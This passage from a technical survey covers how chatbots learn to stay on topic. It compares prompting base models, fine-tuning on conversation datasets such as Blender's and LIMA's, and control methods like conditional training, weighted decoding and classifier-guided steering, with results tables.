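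Other results suggest that a good part would. On the fixed conversation snippets that Google had also used for Meena, tuning raised the share of sensible replies from 80.2% to 92.8%, and of specific replies from 49.8% to 77.1%, before the model learned to search.

These figures also weaken the case for relying on better prediction. Going from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters raised the pretrained model's sensibleness from 76.6% to 80.2% and its specificity from 46.5% to 49.8%. Tuning the smallest model raised its scores to 81.8% and 74.8%, so it beat a pretrained model almost 70 times its size on both measures. The largest pretrained model scored 65% on SSA, while Meena scored 74% on the same snippets with a similar way of picking replies. Different raters judged the two, so the comparison is rough, but LaMDA's extra size and training text clearly didn't produce the rise expected from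 Meena's trend.

### Can a few examples in the prompt replace tuning?

The pretrained model that played Mount Everest in the LaMDA paper had only one line of context. Base models may be able to pursue a user's goal well if the context makes clear what kind of conversation they are in. Lin and colleagues tested this idea with a method called URIAL, which puts a description of a helpful assistant and three example exchanges, about 1,000 tokens in total, before the user's question. They wrote the example answers in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a short summary.

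OpenAI models scored answers to 1,000 test requests from 1 to 5. The base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for its official instruction-tuned version. With URIAL, the base version of Llama-2-70B also scored higher than its tuned version (4.74 to 4.67), but the base version of the smaller Llama-2-7B scored lower (4.33 to 4.47). Without examples, and with only a template marking where the question and answer begin, the base Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90.

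Lin and colleagues also looked at which tokens tuning changes. They had a tuned model write an answer, then checked how the base model ranked each token in it. The base model ranked the tuned model's token first in 77.7% of positions and in its top three in 92.2%. The differences were mostly in words of style and caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and were largest near the start of the answer.

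This evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look, because at each position the base model was continuing an answer that the tuned model had begun. A few early tokens can establish what kind of text it is, and then the two models agree. In the chess example, a few words might be enough to move the weight from 0.7 to 0.98, but that shift would change the whole conversation.

Some direct evidence suggests that the helpful speaker is already present in base models. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in tuned models' internal activity that corresponds to acting as an assistant. When the researchers pushed the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along this direction and had them complete sentences about themselves, the completions tended to come from helpful kinds of people. The paper concludes that tuning mainly builds on characters the base model has already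 learned.

URIAL's main test scored single answers, though, and its evidence for longer chats, the most important part for conversation, was a case study. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) ran URIAL on MT-Bench, which asks a question and a follow-up and uses a model to score each answer out of 10. With URIAL, the base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 on the first turn and 5.04 on the second, while the tuned GPT-4 scored 8.96 and 9.03. Llama-3-70B fell from 7.71 to 5.09 with URIAL, while its tuned version fell only from 8.96 to 8.51.

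One explanation is that URIAL's examples were all single exchanges, so the prompt resembled text in which nobody asks a follow-up question. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding two-turn examples. Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, closing more than half the gap to the tuned version's 7.73. Using six two-turn examples instead of three brought no further gain.

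With up to 50 single-turn examples, prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples gave Mistral-7B almost identical first-turn scores. On the second turn, adding examples to the prompt made the answers worse, while adding fine-tuning examples made them better, even though none of the examples contained a follow-up. So fine-tuning, unlike prompting, taught the model something that carried over to conversations longer than the examples.

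URIAL's written rules about how an assistant should behave had hardly any effect on the scores, and nearly all of the benefit came from the examples. Those rules concerned helpfulness and honesty, and Zhao and colleagues did not test a rule about staying on a subject. But a base model would probably respond better to a sample conversation in which someone stays on chess than to an instruction to stay on chess. The answers in the examples also have to match their questions. When the researchers put six examples in the prompt and moved each answer to the wrong question, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.13, on a scale where the minimum is 1.

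How the software picks tokens also made a large difference. With no examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.52 on the first turn when the software always took the most probable token and penalised repetition, compared with 6.99 with URIAL. Random sampling made the base model much worse but barely affected the tuned one. Some reports that base models can't follow instructions may therefore reflect poor settings.

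### Tests of base models in longer conversations

Most recent work on base models in multi-turn chat uses them to simulate the user. Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their tuned versions on five collections of conversations, including Reddit threads, chats with AI models and travel planning. On open-ended conversations, the larger base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on a measure of how closely a set of generated messages matches a set of human ones, where 1 means indistinguishable. Tuned models scored substantially lower.

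The travel-planning conversations show how resembling people differs from pursuing a goal. In one, the user had ten private preferences, including outdoor seating because of COVID. The other speaker opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?" The human user said they were all right, and the base model said it was doing great. The tuned model said it was in town for the day and wanted recommendations for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. On average, tuned models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, while people expressed 0.9 and base models 0.9 to 1.2. The base model's answer is a better imitation of a person, but the tuned model's answer, though clumsy, would be more useful if someone had asked the model to get the itinerary planned.

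Kang and colleagues also report that base models occasionally write something that doesn't belong in the conversation, and that they lose track of a speaker's intentions over long stretches. To address this, they have the base model write several candidate messages and a tuned model choose among them, without rewriting any. On customer-service-style dialogues, this brought the order in which speakers informed, asked and answered closer to the human pattern than base models alone did.

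Base models make use of a stated goal. Giving the base model Llama3-8b-Base summaries of users' aims lowered its perplexity on users' messages from 89.98 to 40.86. The summaries also helped the User LM of Naous and colleagues.

Results from October 2026 suggest, however, that imitation alone doesn't teach a model to carry a goal through a whole conversation. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested simulated users on 2,000 goals, with four conversations per goal. A conversation counted as valid if it ended properly, passed basic quality checks, conveyed at least 80% of the goal's parts and was classified as human by at least one of three detectors. The best earlier simulator, which had learned only by imitating real users' messages, produced valid conversations 14.1% of the time. Gul and colleagues started with a similar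 imitator and raised the rate to 46.2% by adding reinforcement learning that rewarded covering the goal and sounding natural.

These simulators were fine-tuned on users' messages, so they were not base models, but the fine-tuning used the same next-token objective as pretraining. They had the goal in their context and still wandered off or stopped early. The new simulator had an advantage because its training rewards closely resembled the test, so the size of the improvement is less informative than the low starting point. None of these three studies had a base model play the assistant in a long conversation with an assigned topic, which would be the most direct test.

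### Raw text now includes chat transcripts

The line between training on raw text and training for chat has also become less clear. In *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026), researchers pretrained very small models from scratch on about 1.5 billion tokens, all from chat dialogues. The dialogues came from collections such as UltraChat and MOSS, which other researchers had assembled for fine-tuning assistants. The models were trained with ordinary next-token prediction, so they are base models by the usual definition, even though nearly all their training text consisted of an assistant answering a user.

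That is one documented case, and it may not apply to the much larger models from the leading companies, which seldom publish their pretraining data. But people have been posting ChatGPT conversations online since its release, and some of that text has probably ended up in newer pretraining collections. A model trained on many such transcripts would be more likely to follow a request with a helpful answer, which could partly explain why Mistral-7B-v0.2 did so well without any examples. A good result from a recent base model is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can learn from raw text than the same result from Meena, whose training conversations predate assistants like ChatGPT.

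## What does fine-tuning on conversations add?

Fine-tuning on conversations makes some kinds of conversation more probable than they were after pretraining. In the chess example, the base model gave a weight of 0.7 to threads that stay on chess, because 30% of the chess threads in its training data wandered off topic. If a developer fine-tunes it on conversations of which only 2% wander, the weight moves towards 0.98. The weight falls if the new conversations wander more often than the old ones.

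### The same loss, counted only on the reply

A fine-tuning example has two parts, a context x and the reply y that someone gave. Roller and colleagues write the loss for one example as

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in the reply. This is the prediction loss from pretraining, except that the sum covers only the reply. The model reads the context, but the loss doesn't penalise it for failing to predict what the user wrote.

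*Instruct Once, Chat Consistently in Multiple Rounds* (Wang, Leong et al., 2024) describes two ways to prepare the training examples. Developers can split a conversation into several examples, one for each reply, or they can feed in the whole conversation once and mask the user's tokens so that they don't count toward the training loss. The second is more efficient.

The context can also include a description of the speaker (a persona) or the name of a topic, added as extra text before the first message. Training doesn't specify how the model should use this text, so the model learns to use a topic line only as far as it helps predict the replies. If people discuss chess in conversations that carry the line "Chess", the model lowers its loss by writing about chess after that line. If they talk about their pets instead, the line barely helps the model predict what they say.

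During fine-tuning, the earlier turns in the context come from the recorded conversation, not from the model. If the model later goes off topic in its third reply, it may face a situation its training never included, and it has had no practice returning to the topic.

### The conversations Blender learned from

Facebook's chatbot Blender is a good test of what fine-tuning on conversations adds, because its pretraining already used the reply-only loss. In pretraining, it learned to predict each of 1.5 billion Reddit comments from the thread above it. Fine-tuning mainly changed the kind of conversation it learned from.

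Roller and colleagues fine-tuned on four collections of conversations, all written by crowdworkers. In one, ConvAI2 (140,000 utterances), pairs of strangers got to know each other, each playing a persona of a few sentences. In another, Empathetic Dialogues (50,000), one person described an emotional situation and the other listened. Wizard of Wikipedia (194,000) is the closest to topic control, because every conversation began with a topic drawn at random from about 1,250, such as e-books or toga parties, which the speakers had to discuss in depth.

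The fourth collection, Blended Skill Talk (76,000), was meant to teach the model to mix the other three. According to *Can You Put it All Together* (Smith, Williamson and colleagues, 2020), each conversation continued from two messages from one of the other collections, chosen with equal probability. Both speakers had short personas, and one of them also saw three suggested replies, one from a model trained on each of the other collections. When the opening came from Wizard of Wikipedia, the speakers also saw the name of its topic. About a third of the blended conversations therefore had a topic line, and Blender received the same line in its context.

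The speakers did not have to stay on that topic. In Smith and colleagues' sample conversation, the topic is "Video game design". The first six new messages are about games. Then one speaker asks what other hobbies the partner's son has, and the rest of the conversation covers kites, insects, football and a pair of cat-eye glasses. A model trained on this example gets a lower loss if it drops the topic halfway through.

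### What the fine-tuning changed

Roller and colleagues compared the 2.7-billion-parameter model before and after fine-tuning. Perplexity is the average over held-out parts of the four collections. The other columns show how often raters preferred talking to Blender when comparing its chats with Meena's or with chats between two people.

| Version of Blender | Perplexity | Preferred to Meena | Preferred to people |
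|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 13.71 | 53% | 36% |
| Fine-tuned | 8.98 | 75% | 49% |
| Fine-tuned, no minimum reply length | 8.98 | 50% | 21% |

The fall in perplexity mainly shows that the model had learned how these crowdworkers talk. In human comparisons, the fine-tuned model was clearly better than Meena, while the Reddit-only model was not significantly better. Even a fine-tuned version with 90 million parameters beat Meena in 61% of comparisons, which suggests that fine-tuning on the right conversations helped more than a thirtyfold increase in size. LaMDA's results were similar.

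The last row of the table shows that much of Blender's success depended on a minimum reply length, a setting that has nothing to do with training. Blender generated replies with beam search, which keeps several partial replies at each step and finally takes one of the most probable. This method favours short replies, so Roller and colleagues set a minimum of 20 tokens. The minimum raised the average length from 9.5 tokens to 21.3, though a longer reply is not necessarily closer to the topic. Without the minimum, the fine-tuned model only tied with Meena and did no better than the Reddit-only model with the minimum.

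### Why Blender kept changing the subject

None of these comparisons tested whether Blender followed a topic, and giving it a topic had made no noticeable difference to its ratings in self-chat. Roller and colleagues suspected that its tendency to change the subject came from the ConvAI2 dataset. They noted that the Wizard of Wikipedia dataset doesn't have this tendency, because its designers set out to avoid it.

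The chat logs fit this explanation. In 100 conversations with crowdworkers, the fine-tuned model wrote "have any hobbies" 34 times and "do you have" 110 times. In the same number of messages between people, the first phrase never appeared and the second appeared 6 times. People ask such questions when they meet a stranger, as the ConvAI2 speakers were doing.

Wizard of Wikipedia was the largest of the four collections, but its style did not dominate. An experiment by Smith and colleagues suggests why. Their model chose its replies from a stock of training messages instead of writing them, so the researchers could count how many came from each collection. After training on the three original collections, it took 64.4% of its replies in blended conversations from ConvAI2 and only 11.3% from Wizard of Wikipedia. In the training data, only ConvAI2 had personas and only Wizard of Wikipedia had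 topic lines. The blended conversations all had personas, and the model had apparently learned to associate personas with personal chat.

Smith and colleagues then added both a persona and a topic to every training conversation that lacked them. The share of ConvAI2 replies fell to 38.9%, and the share from Wizard of Wikipedia rose to 29.4%. So the model had been using the extra lines as clues to the kind of conversation, much as the hidden-type account of base models would predict. But the change weakened topic control. The topics added to ConvAI2 chats afterwards did not have to match what the speakers had discussed, so the topic line became a less reliable guide to the subject.

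Human ratings gave little reason to prefer models that had learned the habit of discussing a topic in depth. People chatted with these models and rated how much they would like a long conversation with each. The model trained only on Wizard of Wikipedia, the one dataset built around staying on a topic, averaged 2.6 out of 5. The ConvAI2 and Empathetic Dialogues models each averaged 3.0, and a model trained on everything averaged 3.6, with margins of error of 0.2 to 0.3. A developer who chose training data by these ratings would have moved away from Wizard of Wikipedia.

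### Changing only the consistency of the data

The evidence from Blender is indirect because its four collections differ in many ways at once. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *ConsistentChat*. They fine-tuned the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on three sets of about 10,000 conversations each, one with high consistency, one with low consistency and one chosen at random. All three sets came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT and GPT-4 that users shared.

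Two large models then scored the replies from 1 to 10 for how well they fitted the conversation, and were told to consider flow, coherence and adherence to the main topic. Replies from the model trained on inconsistent conversations averaged 5.33, compared with 6.55 for the model trained on random conversations and 6.70 for the one trained on consistent conversations.

This supports the view that models learn how closely to stay on topic from the conversations they are fine-tuned on, but mostly by showing that inconsistent conversations do clear harm. Choosing consistent conversations over random ones raised the score by only 0.15, and most of that gain came from one judge on one of the two tests. The inconsistent conversations may have been worse in other ways, because the model trained on them also scored lower on single questions (6.60, against 7.61 for the random set), where there is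 no earlier topic to lose.

Models can also learn to pursue goals from examples. Wang and colleagues used TOPDIAL, a collection of conversations in which one speaker has to lead the other towards a target, such as playing a particular song. They gave the base model LLaMA-7B the target, some background facts and the conversation so far. It succeeded 35.89% of the time without fine-tuning, and 65.56% of the time with identical instructions after fine-tuning on about 12,600 such conversations. GPT-3.5-Turbo achieved about the same rate without fine-tuning (65.22%).

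The base model was given the goal in both cases, but it lacked examples of people acting on such a goal. These figures don't measure success over whole conversations, because the model always continued a reference conversation that had already moved towards the target.

Wang and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning did not stop replies from becoming less consistent as conversations went on. They suspected that training one model on both speakers' words blurs the roles, so they instead gave each speaker a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. In fantasy role-play, this raised LLaMA-7B's estimated consistency from 0.449 to 0.563, where 1 would mean a classifier was certain that every reply was consistent. It helped much less with reaching goals on TOPDIAL, where LLaMA-7B's success rate rose only to 66.89% and Llama 2-Chat's fell from 73.97% to 72.20%.

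### Thirty conversations were enough to make a difference

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, found that a strong base model needs very few conversations for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen requests and answers, most of them from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. None contained a follow-up message. They then held ten live conversations with the resulting model, LIMA, and labelled each reply as a failure, a pass or excellent.

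LIMA could refer back to earlier turns, but in six of the ten conversations it failed to follow the user's request within three exchanges. In one, the user asked it to turn an answer about time travel into a fictional essay, but it mostly repeated the answer. When the user later asked for a one-sentence summary of the essay, it returned to its original answer about watching the Moon landing and left out the story it had since written.

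Zhou and colleagues then added 30 multi-turn conversations to the training set. They wrote ten themselves and edited the other twenty from comment threads on Stack Exchange. They fine-tuned the base model again on all 1,030 examples and held ten conversations with the result, starting from the same prompts. Failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. The new model was significantly better in seven conversations and tied in three.

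Ten conversations are too few to estimate the general size of the improvement, especially since turns in the same conversation are not independent. Still, a fall from more than a third of replies to about one in fifty is unlikely to be due to chance. It is also consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a few two-turn examples in the prompt correct much of a base model's weakness on follow-up questions.

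The new model still went off topic occasionally. In the version of the time-travel conversation that Zhou and colleagues print, it suggested a title about ancient astronauts for a story with no aliens or astronauts. When the user objected, it acknowledged the mismatch but then defended the title.

LIMA also gives a reason not to use perplexity to decide when to stop fine-tuning. As training went on, perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange answers got worse while the replies got better, so Zhou and colleagues had to choose the final version by hand.

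### Does fine-tuning only bring out what the model already knew?

Zhou and colleagues argued from these results that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later tuning teaches it which format to use with users. They call this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. Thirty conversations do seem far too few to teach a model what a topic is or how a follow-up question relates to an earlier answer. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the hypothesis the dominant view, and cites work in which tuning mainly shifted stylistic words and sharpened the model's attention to the instruction's tokens.

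Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that supporters of the hypothesis had mostly tested chat, where much of the improvement is in style. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and separately on 1,000 worked examples of school mathematics. On a mathematics test, the LIMA model got 14.7% right and the mathematics model 46.5%. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the researchers added more. Across several tasks, performance grew roughly as a power of the number of examples, with no early plateau.

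They also had GPT-4o judge the same mathematics answers, using LIMA's own instructions for comparing replies. It preferred the LIMA-style model in 84.4% of cases and the far more accurate one in 0.24%. This casts doubt on any claim about fine-tuning that depends on a judge's general preference. LIMA's conversation results are less vulnerable to this problem because its researchers checked whether each reply met the request.

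*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) takes a position in between. It tried to separate the superficial part of tuning from the rest and give only that part to a base model. This made the model safer and less toxic, but it still trailed the fully tuned model on mathematics and on questions that test truthfulness.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that the original statement of the hypothesis never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Supporters argue that tuning needs few examples, that it changes few weights, or that a prompt alone can do much of the same work, and these are different claims. Critics assume that a model that already had an ability would reach its best performance after a handful of examples, but the hypothesis doesn't strictly say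 this.

For topic control, the hypothesis seems more right than wrong. A base model that can plausibly continue a chess forum must already distinguish chess from complaints about a landlord, but it lacks a tendency to stay on chess. It is less clear whether the hypothesis holds for goals. Keeping a Spanish learner practising probably needs little beyond the right habit, but diagnosing why a student keeps making the same algebra mistake also needs the kind of reasoning that improved with thousands of examples. No experiment described here separates habit from reasoning in conversation.

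### Conversations written to stay on topic

If a model imitates the conversations it is trained on, developers can try to write better ones. Chen and colleagues did this with ConsistentChat, a collection of about 15,000 conversations containing 224,392 utterances, all written by a language model. They began with nine purposes for a conversation, including solving a problem, learning something, getting emotional support and buying something. They gave each purpose one or more patterns for how the conversation should develop, such as moving from diagnosing a problem to finding a better solution.

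Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, a large model from Alibaba, first wrote all of the user's questions for a conversation, following the pattern. It then wrote all of the answers together. The usual method alternates between question and answer, so each new question can take the conversation in an unplanned direction. Writing the questions first prevents this and lets the model write early answers that prepare for later questions.

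Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on ConsistentChat and, for comparison, on samples of similar size from four other collections. The table gives average consistency scores out of 10, from the same kind of judging as in the ShareGPT experiment.

| Training conversations | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6.36 | 4.87 | 3.42 |
| LmsysChat | 6.09 | 5.48 | 5.50 |
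| ChatAlpaca | 6.66 | 6.64 | 5.81 |
| UltraChat | 7.01 | 6.67 | 6.19 |
| ShareGPT | 7.10 | 6.52 | 6.34 |
| ConsistentChat | 7.32 | 6.93 | 6.65 |

Every model scored highest when fine-tuned on ConsistentChat, but only by 3–5% over the next-best collection. Chen and colleagues claim a 20–30% improvement in consistency, which roughly matches the gain over LmsysChat, the weakest collection. Alibaba's own tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B scored 7.63, higher than any of the models in that column.

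Fine-tuning Qwen on LmsysChat, a dataset of real conversations between users and a variety of chatbots, made it less consistent than it had been with no fine-tuning. Real conversations are therefore not always good training data, although the cause could be weak chatbots' answers as much as users who jump between subjects.

The scores also depend heavily on the judges. One of the two was the same Qwen model that wrote ConsistentChat, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people still need to check the results. In a published example from the role-play test, a merchant has told his wife to take the children out while he "finishes off" a cat. The model trained on UltraChat got 6 out of 10 for proposing a picnic. The model trained on ConsistentChat got 9 for a reply with a promise to stick to the task at hand followed by a statement that the cats could wait, even though the cat was the task.

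### Do the extra examples have to be conversations?

*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well chatbots answer late in a conversation, while controlling for how hard the last question is. It takes requests from an existing test of single questions and puts up to seven related questions, with answers, before each one. The final request is unchanged and makes sense on its own. A judge model then compares a chatbot's answer at the end of the conversation with its answer to the request alone. If the chatbot handled both equally well, its later answer would win half the time.

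Most of the chatbots tested in March 2026 fell short of that. The later answer won 40.2% of the time for GPT-5 Chat, 47.6% for GPT-5.2 and 38.9% for Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Qwen 3 8B was the exception, at 53.2%.

Graf and colleagues then tried to close the gap by fine-tuning an earlier stage of Olmo 3 7B on 10,000 more conversations. For each one, GPT-4.1 took a real user's request and wrote messages to go before it, either rewordings of the request or related questions. Because GPT-4.1 wrote these messages independently of one another, there was no simulated user who could gradually drift off topic. The win rate of Olmo's later answers rose from 30.1% to 42.9%.

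Graf and colleagues tested whether any 10,000 good examples would have had the same effect by repeating the training with the conversations cut to different lengths. This version also included conversations that a model had with itself. The last column compares Olmo's later answers with GPT-4's answers to the single request, adjusted for length.

| Added training data | Wins against its own single answer | Wins against GPT-4's single answer |
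|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1% | 10.0% |
| Cut to one user turn | 40.2% | 16.9% |
| Cut to two user turns | 43.5% | 20.7% |
| Up to eight user turns | 41.9% | 20.7% |

Single-turn examples produced most of the improvement on both measures. A second turn helped further, but additional turns made no clear difference. Each figure comes from one training run, so gaps of a point or two mean little. Olmo most likely benefited mainly from more chat written by stronger models, and less from seeing that a conversation can have a second question. That would also explain how LIMA could improve so much with only 30 conversations.

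Adding the 10,000 conversations lowered Olmo's score on a test of following exact instructions from 81.3 to 76.7, and on a test of general knowledge from 66.7 to 61.4. Adding the conversations during preference training instead largely avoided these losses but improved conversation less.

The test is a good measure of whether a long history makes answers worse, but a model could do well on it without following the conversation, because the last request can be understood on its own. In the training data, the earlier questions were all rewordings of the final request or closely related to it, and ConsistentChat's simulated users keep to one core topic by design. Neither dataset was built to show users trying to move the conversation away from an assigned topic, so a model trained on them gets little practice in staying on topic when a user does this.

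## Can a control signal set the topic?

A control signal can make a model write about sport or ask more questions. It is much less effective at making replies fit what the user has just said. In recent chat models, a written instruction usually controls the topic better than a direct change to the model's internal state.

Blender's topic line was a weak control signal because many speakers in its training data were free to leave the topic. Later methods tie the signal more closely to the reply.

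### Training on labelled replies

In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019; not Clark and colleagues' interview study of the same name), See, Roller and colleagues compared two control methods on a chatbot that was small by today's standards. They had trained it first on 2.5 million pairs of Twitter messages and replies, then on PersonaChat, a collection of chats between strangers getting to know each other.

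In conditional training, a program labels every reply in the training data for the attribute that researchers want to control, such as whether it contains a question mark. The model takes the label z as an extra input and learns P(y|x,z), the probability of a reply y given the context x and the label. The loss is otherwise the usual one for fine-tuning. After training, a developer chooses the value of z.

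See and colleagues wanted to control the share of questions over a whole conversation, so they used a control variable z with values from 0 to 10. For example, 70% of the training replies labelled z = 7 contained a question. Raising z from 0 to 10 increased the share of the model's replies with a question from 1.4% to 97.7%. Adding a rule against repeating pairs of words cut the share at z = 10 to 79.7%, because the rule also blocked common openings such as "do you". Applying the rule only when ranking finished replies raised the share to 99.5%.

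The same method failed to make replies more related to the partner's last message. The uncontrolled chatbot often ignored that message and asked something like "Do you have any pets?" The researchers labelled each training reply by how similar it was to the message before it, but the trained model barely used the label. They concluded that the model could learn simple features of its output, but not relationships between input and output.

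Bayes' rule suggests why:

$$\log P(y \mid x,z) = \log P(y \mid x) + \log P(z \mid x,y) - \log P(z \mid x)$$

The first term on the right is how likely the model was to write the reply without the label. The middle term, which control adds, measures how well the reply matches the label. The last term is the same for every reply, so it doesn't affect the choice.

For questions, the middle term depends only on the reply, since anyone can spot a question mark without reading the user's message. The model can therefore learn to make "do you" and "?" more likely when z is high. Relatedness also depends on the message. "I do, usually at Starbucks" is closely related to a question about coffee but unrelated to one about dogs, so the model can't just favor certain words and has to compare the reply with the message. A small network trained on about 9,000 conversations may have been too weak to learn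 this, and a larger one might.

A topic can be an attribute of the output alone, as in "write about sport", or of the relation between the output and the context, as in "stay on whatever the user is talking about".

### Changing the score of each word

Weighted decoding leaves the trained model alone and changes how the software picks words. Each candidate word w receives a score

$$\text{score}(w) = \log P(w \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}) + \sum_i \lambda_i f_i(w)$$

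which the software adds to the running score of the reply so far. Each f is a feature of the word, which may also depend on the context, and λ is a weight that the developer sets. In effect, a hand-written score replaces the middle term of Bayes' rule.

See and colleagues controlled relatedness using the similarity between the word's embedding (a list of numbers representing its meaning) and an embedding of the partner's last message. The software computes this similarity, so the model doesn't have to learn it, and a developer can force the effect by raising λ.

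When someone asked the chatbot whether it often went to get coffee, the uncontrolled version replied that it did when it wasn't playing the piano. With a weight of 5, it gave a better answer, that it usually went to Starbucks. At 8, the reply was "Not usually, especially when you drink latte." At 11, it was little more than a list, "Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc." The feature scores words one at a time, so the easiest way to get a high score is to keep naming drinks.

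See and colleagues then tested 28 configurations of the chatbot, covering all the attributes they controlled. More than 100 crowdworkers chatted with each configuration for six turns and then rated it, mostly on scales from 1 to 4. The table gives the results for relatedness, adjusted for how generous each rater was. Similarity is an automatic measure of how close the replies were to the partner's last message.

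| Weight | Similarity | Makes sense | Listening | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.09 | 3.12 | 2.73 | 2.45 |
| 0 (no control) | 0.14 | 3.70 | 3.21 | 2.97 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 3.41 | 3.13 | 2.83 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 3.12 | 2.90 | 2.42 |
| 13 | 0.73 | 2.63 | 2.49 | 2.06 |

No weight did better than leaving relatedness uncontrolled. At a weight of 5, the fall in the makes-sense score from 3.70 to 3.41 is well outside the margin of error (about 0.1), though the fall in the listening score is not. These results surprised the researchers, who had read 100 examples and judged that a weight of 5 made the chatbot less likely to ignore the user. They suspected that crowdworkers minded slightly nonsensical replies more than the researchers did, and generic, unrelated ones less.

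The similarity column suggests that the control may also have been too strong. Replies written by people in PersonaChat had an average similarity of 0.17, close to the uncontrolled chatbot's 0.14, but a weight of 5 raised the figure to more than twice the human level. The researchers didn't have people rate any weight between 0 and 5, so a lower weight might have helped. Similarity of vocabulary is also a poor measure of relatedness, because people who are listening don't usually repeat the words they just heard.

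Controlling how often the chatbot asked questions worked better. Raters found it most engaging when about 66% of its replies contained a question, compared with 29% for people in PersonaChat. That version scored 2.99 for engagingness, close to the 3.04 for human partners, but raters judged it human far less often than they did real people.

### Steering with a topic classifier

In *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020) tried to control named topics: business, sport, and science and technology. They also controlled three styles (positive, negative and questioning). They cite See and colleagues as finding that controlling relatedness makes chats more engaging, but that study did not find this. Their own topics are features of the output, which should be easier to control than relatedness.

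They used DialoGPT without changing its weights. For the topics, they trained a small classifier on 120,000 labelled news texts to recognise the subject from DialoGPT's internal state. While DialoGPT writes, the classifier estimates the probability p(a) that the reply so far is about topic a. The software then works out the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the internal state would raise that probability fastest, and moves the state that way:

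$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla \log p(a \mid H+\Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla \log p(a \mid H+\Delta H)\rVert^{\gamma}}$$

H is the model's stored state of the conversation so far, and ΔH is the change to it, which starts at zero. The step size α sets how far each update goes, and γ sets how strongly to even out large and small gradients. The software repeats the update several times for every token and makes further adjustments to keep the text close to DialoGPT's normal output. The classifier supplies the middle term of Bayes' rule, and unlike weighted decoding, it scores the reply so far instead of one word at a time.

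This plug-and-play method, which some of the same researchers had earlier helped to develop for general text, took 148.5 seconds per token on their graphics card. A 20-token reply would have taken about 50 minutes. They therefore used it once to generate replies, then trained adapters (small sets of extra weights) to produce similar replies directly. Training one model to imitate a slower system is known as distillation. At each layer, the adapter changes the hidden state h (the numbers passed from one layer to the next) to

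$$\text{Adapter}(h) = h + \text{ReLU}(\text{LN}(h)\,W_E)\,W_D$$

Layer normalization (LN) rescales the numbers, W_E compresses them into a shorter list, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and W_D expands the list again. Training changes only W_E and W_D. Each topic or style increases the number of parameters by less than 1.5%. The time per token fell to 0.123 seconds.

*Taming the Beast* (Madotto, 2021) reports the share of replies that a separate classifier assigned to the intended topic. Perplexity, computed with the language model GPT-2, is a rough measure of fluency and is averaged over the three topics and three styles.

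| Method | Business | Sport | Science and technology | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 17.4% | 27.9% | 91.0% | 39.6 |
| Weighted decoding | 19.4% | 36.8% | 91.0% | 53.0 |
| Plug-and-play | 47.3% | 59.2% | 93.0% | 45.9 |
| Adapters | 68.7% | 83.1% | 99.0% | 41.6 |

The adapters outscored the method that produced their training data, and repeated filtering is one likely reason. For every method, the software generated ten replies and kept the one that best satisfied the steering classifier. The adapters probably learned from replies that had passed this filter, and their own replies were then filtered the same way in the test.

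The science scores are weak evidence of control, because DialoGPT scored 91% without any steering. Madotto and colleagues think this is because it was trained on Reddit conversations, which are often about technology. The classifier used for scoring may also have raised the score. It was trained on news texts sorted into four topics, with no option for "none of these", so it had to assign even small talk to one of them.

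Human judgments supported the ranking. Annotators saw a conversation with two possible replies and chose the one that better fitted the intended topic or style. Adapters beat plug-and-play steering, which beat both weighted decoding and plain DialoGPT. Replies by people came last, which is unsurprising because nobody had asked those people to write about the topic. The methods did not differ significantly in how human their replies seemed, but annotators often answered "both", so the test may have missed small differences.

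The researchers also read 200 replies from the adapters. These sounded natural after open-ended messages, but could be abrupt when the conversation left little room for the topic. For example, the paper opens with two people arranging to go bull riding the following week. The version steered towards sport suggests a time and offers to bring a friend who rides bulls. The version steered towards business agrees to wait until after work, then says that its shift ends "in the middle east".

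Steered replies also used a small vocabulary. Words such as "football" and "android" clearly indicate a topic, but the business replies relied on words like "car" and "store", which are common in all sorts of conversation. A reply could therefore use the right words without sounding like business. The classifier doesn't check whether the reply answers the previous message, so the steering doesn't discourage abrupt changes of subject.

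### Planning the topic before writing

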